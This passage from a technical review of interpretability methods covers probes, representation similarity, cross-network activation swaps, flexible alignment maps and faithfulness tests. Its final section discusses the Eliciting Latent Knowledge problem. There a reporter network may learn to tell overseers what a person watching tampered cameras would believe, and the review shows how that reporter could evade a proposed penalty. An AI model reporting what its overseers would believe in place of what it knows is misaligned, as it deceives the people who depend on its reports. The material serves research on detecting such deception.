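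*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports that removing a direction that was a plausible cause of a language model's errors made the errors more frequent. The model had 160 million parameters and, partway through training, chose the wrong name more often than chance. The direction encoded whether a name had already appeared. Removing it lowered accuracy from 31.7% to 29.0%, and removing four times as much lowered it to 23.0%. A test that measured only whether the output changed would have counted this as a success.

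### Shared information with little effect on answers

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) asked whether information shared by several models affects their answers. They gave 14 language models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. They trained a linear probe on each model to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then applied the probe to the other models. These transferred probes were right 66% of the time, compared with 55% with shuffled labels and 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome.

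They then removed from each model's activations the directions that best predicted correctness, and only 1.5% of answers changed. This test used only the five problems that all 14 models had solved. On the 224 problems that at least ten models had solved, 5.5% of answers changed on average, ranging from 3% to 7% across eight models.

Usama and Chang conclude that the models share information about correctness but mostly don't use it to produce their answers. The evidence for both claims is limited. The probe beat the simplest guess by only about three points, and it might have done so by detecting the type of problem, if models solve some types more often than others. Information about correctness could also affect how confident a model's answers sound, which a count of changed answers would miss.

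They also split each model at the first layer where a correctness probe beat chance. Average CKA between models was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. They infer that findings about how models process their input should transfer between models, while findings about reasoning in late layers probably won't.

Other evidence doesn't support such a sharp boundary. Wolfram and Schein found that late layers were about as similar across models as early ones, and Armstrong and colleagues transferred correctness directions at three quarters of the depth. Usama and Chang also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in a separate comparison, so the drop may depend on how they divided the layers.

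CKA was also higher on problems that most models failed (0.897) than on those that most solved (0.830), although the reverse was true for mathematics. Usama and Chang take this as evidence that similar representations don't imply similar reasoning. But each group had only about 200 problems. By the formula in the second section, unrelated activations spread evenly over 3,000 dimensions would score about 0.94 with that many inputs. Real activations are less spread out, but the CKA expected by chance could still differ between the groups. Usama and Chang's comparison with untrained models is more convincing evidence, because untrained models had a CKA of 0.864 with each other and trained ones only 0.612.

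### Swaps between two networks

The donor activation in a swap can also come from a different network. In *Model Alignment Search*, Satchel Grant trains maps for such swaps. The method, MAS, gives each network its own orthogonal matrix and a scale factor, which convert its activations to a shared set of coordinates. The first $k$ coordinates should hold everything that the network's behaviour depends on, and the rest should hold everything else.

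To transfer behaviour from network $f$ to network $g$, MAS takes the first $k$ coordinates from $f$ and the rest from $g$, then converts the result back into $g$'s own coordinates:

$$u_g^* = \big[\,u_f Q_f D + u_g Q_g (I - D)\,\big]\,Q_g^{-1}.$$

Here $Q_f$ and $Q_g$ are the two scaled matrices, and $D$ keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the others to zero. If the networks have different widths, $D$ also adds zeros or drops rows. Network $g$ then continues from $u_g^*$ and should behave as $f$ would have.

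Training uses swaps between the networks in both directions and swaps within each network. The swaps within a network train its matrix to separate what affects behaviour from what doesn't. Grant reports the accuracy of the less accurate direction, so a map that works in only one direction scores poorly.

Stitching replaces the whole receiving activation and can draw on source directions that the source network ignores. MAS leaves part of the receiving activation in place, so the transferred part has to work alongside it. In recurrent networks that had learned to count, MAS needed at least four dimensions to transfer the behaviour, compared with two for stitching. MAS also needs fewer matrices for large comparisons. Comparing ten networks takes ten matrices, whereas stitching every pair in both directions takes 90.

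In the counting task, a network reads between 1 and 20 object tokens and must then produce the same number of response tokens. All the networks got more than 99.99% of trials right. Swaps worked well between recurrent networks with different starting weights but poorly between recurrent networks and two-layer transformers, although CKA suggested more similarity.

The failure occurs because, as earlier work had found, the recurrent networks keep a running count, whereas the transformers recount the earlier tokens at every step. Changing one activation in a transformer therefore doesn't change the tokens it will count at the next step. The failure shows that the two kinds of network don't keep the count in interchangeable places, but it doesn't show that the transformer never computes a count.

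Grant also ran swaps that transferred only the count. Some networks had learned variants of the task, such as giving the number of objects modulo 4 or rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. Swaps within each of these networks suggested that it used a single number variable, but swaps between networks trained on different tasks worked less well. Two networks can therefore both use a number but encode it differently.

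The largest experiment used copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a language model, fine-tuned on either toxic or non-toxic text. Swaps between two toxic models were more accurate than swaps between a toxic and a non-toxic one. For the non-toxic models, whether the other model was toxic made no significant difference to accuracy. Grant suggests that researchers could diagnose a new model by comparing it with models known to be toxic. But the fine-tuned models all started from the same weights, so the experiment doesn't show that this would work across model families.

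One variant of MAS is for networks that researchers can record from but not alter, such as brains. It trains on the behaviour of the network they can alter, and also compares each swapped activation with a recorded one that has the values the swap should produce. In a simulation with two artificial networks, this variant gave better swaps into the network treated as unalterable than stitching or directly matching activations did.

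### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

MAS uses orthogonal maps, which can't compute an XOR. The theorem by Sutter and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, shows what can happen with no limit on the map. It makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
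- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm that solves the task can be made to pass every interchange intervention with suitable invertible maps. The proof in effect builds a lookup table. Every input has its own activation, so each activation identifies its input, and the map can assign the algorithm's variables their correct values for that input. If a swap creates a combination of values that no input produces, the map sends that combination to an unused activation that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. Such an activation is always available because uncountably many activations lead to each output and only countably many combinations can occur.

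The assumption that different inputs produce different activations matters most for choosing layers. Sutter and colleagues prove that, given exact arithmetic, transformers with random weights satisfy it at every layer with probability 1. Later layers then still contain the information that a lookup table needs, though it can be much harder to use.

Their main experiment shows how much harder it becomes to tell inputs apart in later layers. The network receives four vectors and must decide whether the first two match if and only if the last two match. In a trained network with three hidden layers, no two of 1.28 million inputs had the same activation. But the smallest distance between inputs with the same answer shrank from 0.085 at the input to 0.0003 in the third hidden layer. For inputs with different answers, it shrank only from 0.17 to 0.09.

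The experiment tested three algorithms at each hidden layer. One computes both equalities first and then compares them. With an orthogonal map, its accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the network has mostly stopped using the separate equalities by then. With an invertible ten-layer network as the map, accuracy was almost perfect at all three layers. The more flexible map therefore hid a difference between layers that appeared with the orthogonal map.

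A flexible map also scored over 80% at the first layer of a network with random weights. In untrained networks, later layers were generally easier to align than earlier ones. So using activations from a later layer doesn't by itself prevent the map from doing the computation.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists but not that training will find it. One algorithm, which copies the first vector and uses it later, scored about 50% with every kind of map. When trained on only 1,000 examples, the flexible map reached 99% on those examples, but when trained on the full set, it reached at most 55% even on the training data. Sutter and colleagues think the map lacked the capacity for the complicated function in the proof.

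In one experiment, researchers intervened at the middle layer of Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters as the models chose between two names. The largest model began to learn this task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map gave nearly perfect accuracy throughout that model's training, including before the first step. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later. The orthogonal map came close to perfect only at the end, and its accuracy rose roughly as the model's own ability did. Even the orthogonal map sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have learned part of the task too.

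In the main experiment, the training and test sentences were different but could share names. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely new names, even the flexible map failed on the untrained model with 410 million parameters. On the trained model, the flexible map still worked perfectly and the orthogonal map worked reasonably well. One would expect this if the map for the untrained model were a lookup table, because it would have no entries for the new names.

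*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts the theorem. It argues that the network implements all these algorithms in a minimal sense, but that most of them explain little, because a good explanation should also let us predict what the network will do with new inputs. If a child compares shapes and faces using a general rule for "same" and "different", we can predict that the child will also be able to compare arrows. We couldn't predict this from a map tailored to particular shapes and faces. The paper cites work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on variations of its task.

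*A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a LessWrong post, raises the separate concern that even an explanation that passes the causal tests may misrepresent the mechanism inside the network. It also notes that for any explanation that holds on one set of inputs, someone can construct a network that behaves identically on those inputs but violates the explanation on others. Testing with new names makes a lookup table much less likely, but it can't rule out every such network.

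### Answers from the receiving network

Even with an orthogonal map, the receiving network's later layers can add information that was never in the source. The verbalizers that Li and colleagues tested probably added information in this way.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* lists three conditions for saying that an activation represents a property. The activation must carry information about the property, the network must use that information for the task, and the activation must be able to misrepresent the property. The last condition suggests testing a verbalizer on questions that the source network gets wrong.

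Suppose the source answers 80% of questions correctly. A verbalizer is supposed to report the source's answers but gives its own instead, which are correct 90% of the time whether or not the source is right. The two agree on at least $0.8 \times 0.9 = 72\%$ of the questions, which may look like a decent result. On the questions the source gets wrong, however, they agree at most 10% of the time, whereas a faithful verbalizer would repeat the source's mistakes.

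Researchers can control those mistakes more closely with an interchange intervention. Suppose the source is processing a question about the capital of Spain, and researchers replace the part of its activation that carries the country with the value from a question about Italy. Both the source's output and the verbalizer's description should change to match. If only the source's output changes, the description must depend on something else, perhaps the verbalizer's own processing of the question. If only the description changes, it reflects information that the source doesn't use. For this test, the reading layer has to be at or above the layer where researchers make the swap.

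### Data that hides the problem

If the base and donor inputs all resemble a map's training data, interchange interventions can't show that the map fails on other kinds of data. For example, the map that Armstrong and colleagues fitted to mathematics problems would have looked adequate on more mathematics problems.

The data can also obscure which of two variables the map uses. If every red image in the training set shows a 0, swapping the colour and swapping the digit lead to the same predicted output. Researchers need some pairs that differ in only one of the variables, such as a red 0 as the base and a red 1 as the donor. Swapping the digit should then change the predicted output, while swapping the colour should not.

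### Should a reader avoid late variables?

Sometimes nobody can check whether an explanation is right. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu considered this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One network, the predictor, forecasts what the cameras will show. A second network, the reporter, reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases where they think they know the answer.

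Training is meant to produce a direct translator, which reports what the predictor has inferred about the diamond. But it might instead produce a human simulator, which reports what a person watching the cameras would believe. Both give the same answers as long as the cameras can be trusted. If a thief tampers with the cameras, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

One proposal is to penalize the reporter for relying on variables that the predictor computes late. The predictor presumably computes what happens to the diamond before it computes what the cameras will show. A direct translator can use the earlier result, so the penalty should favour it over a human simulator that starts from the predicted camera image.

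The counterexample is a human simulator that uses only early variables. If the predictor's early variables already represent the diamond's location and the tampering, the reporter can compute from them what the cameras will show and what a person would conclude. It then avoids the penalty but still gives the person's mistaken answer.

Predicting what a person would believe, as the human simulator does, may take very little computation. Let $D = 1$ if the diamond is there and $S = 1$ if the thief has put a convincing photograph of it in front of the camera. A person will believe that the diamond is there whenever $D + S \geq 1$. A linear probe with a threshold can compute this from the same layer that a direct translator would use to read $D$, so restricting the reporter to an affine map doesn't exclude the human simulator. If 1% of the training cases contain a theft that nobody noticed, the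 human simulator fits the labels better than the direct translator, which disagrees with the labels in those cases.

A penalty on late variables also pushes the reporter towards the input, so the reporter has to do more of the computation itself. In the toy XOR network, a strong enough penalty would favour computing $h$ in the map from the input bits over reading it from the middle layer. The penalty would also make the reporter less likely to use results that the predictor only computes late.

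An interchange intervention could in principle distinguish the two reporters. With no diamond in the vault, swapping $S$ from 0 to 1 should change the human simulator's answer but not the direct translator's. However, researchers could run this test only if they already knew which part of the predictor's activation represents the tampering.
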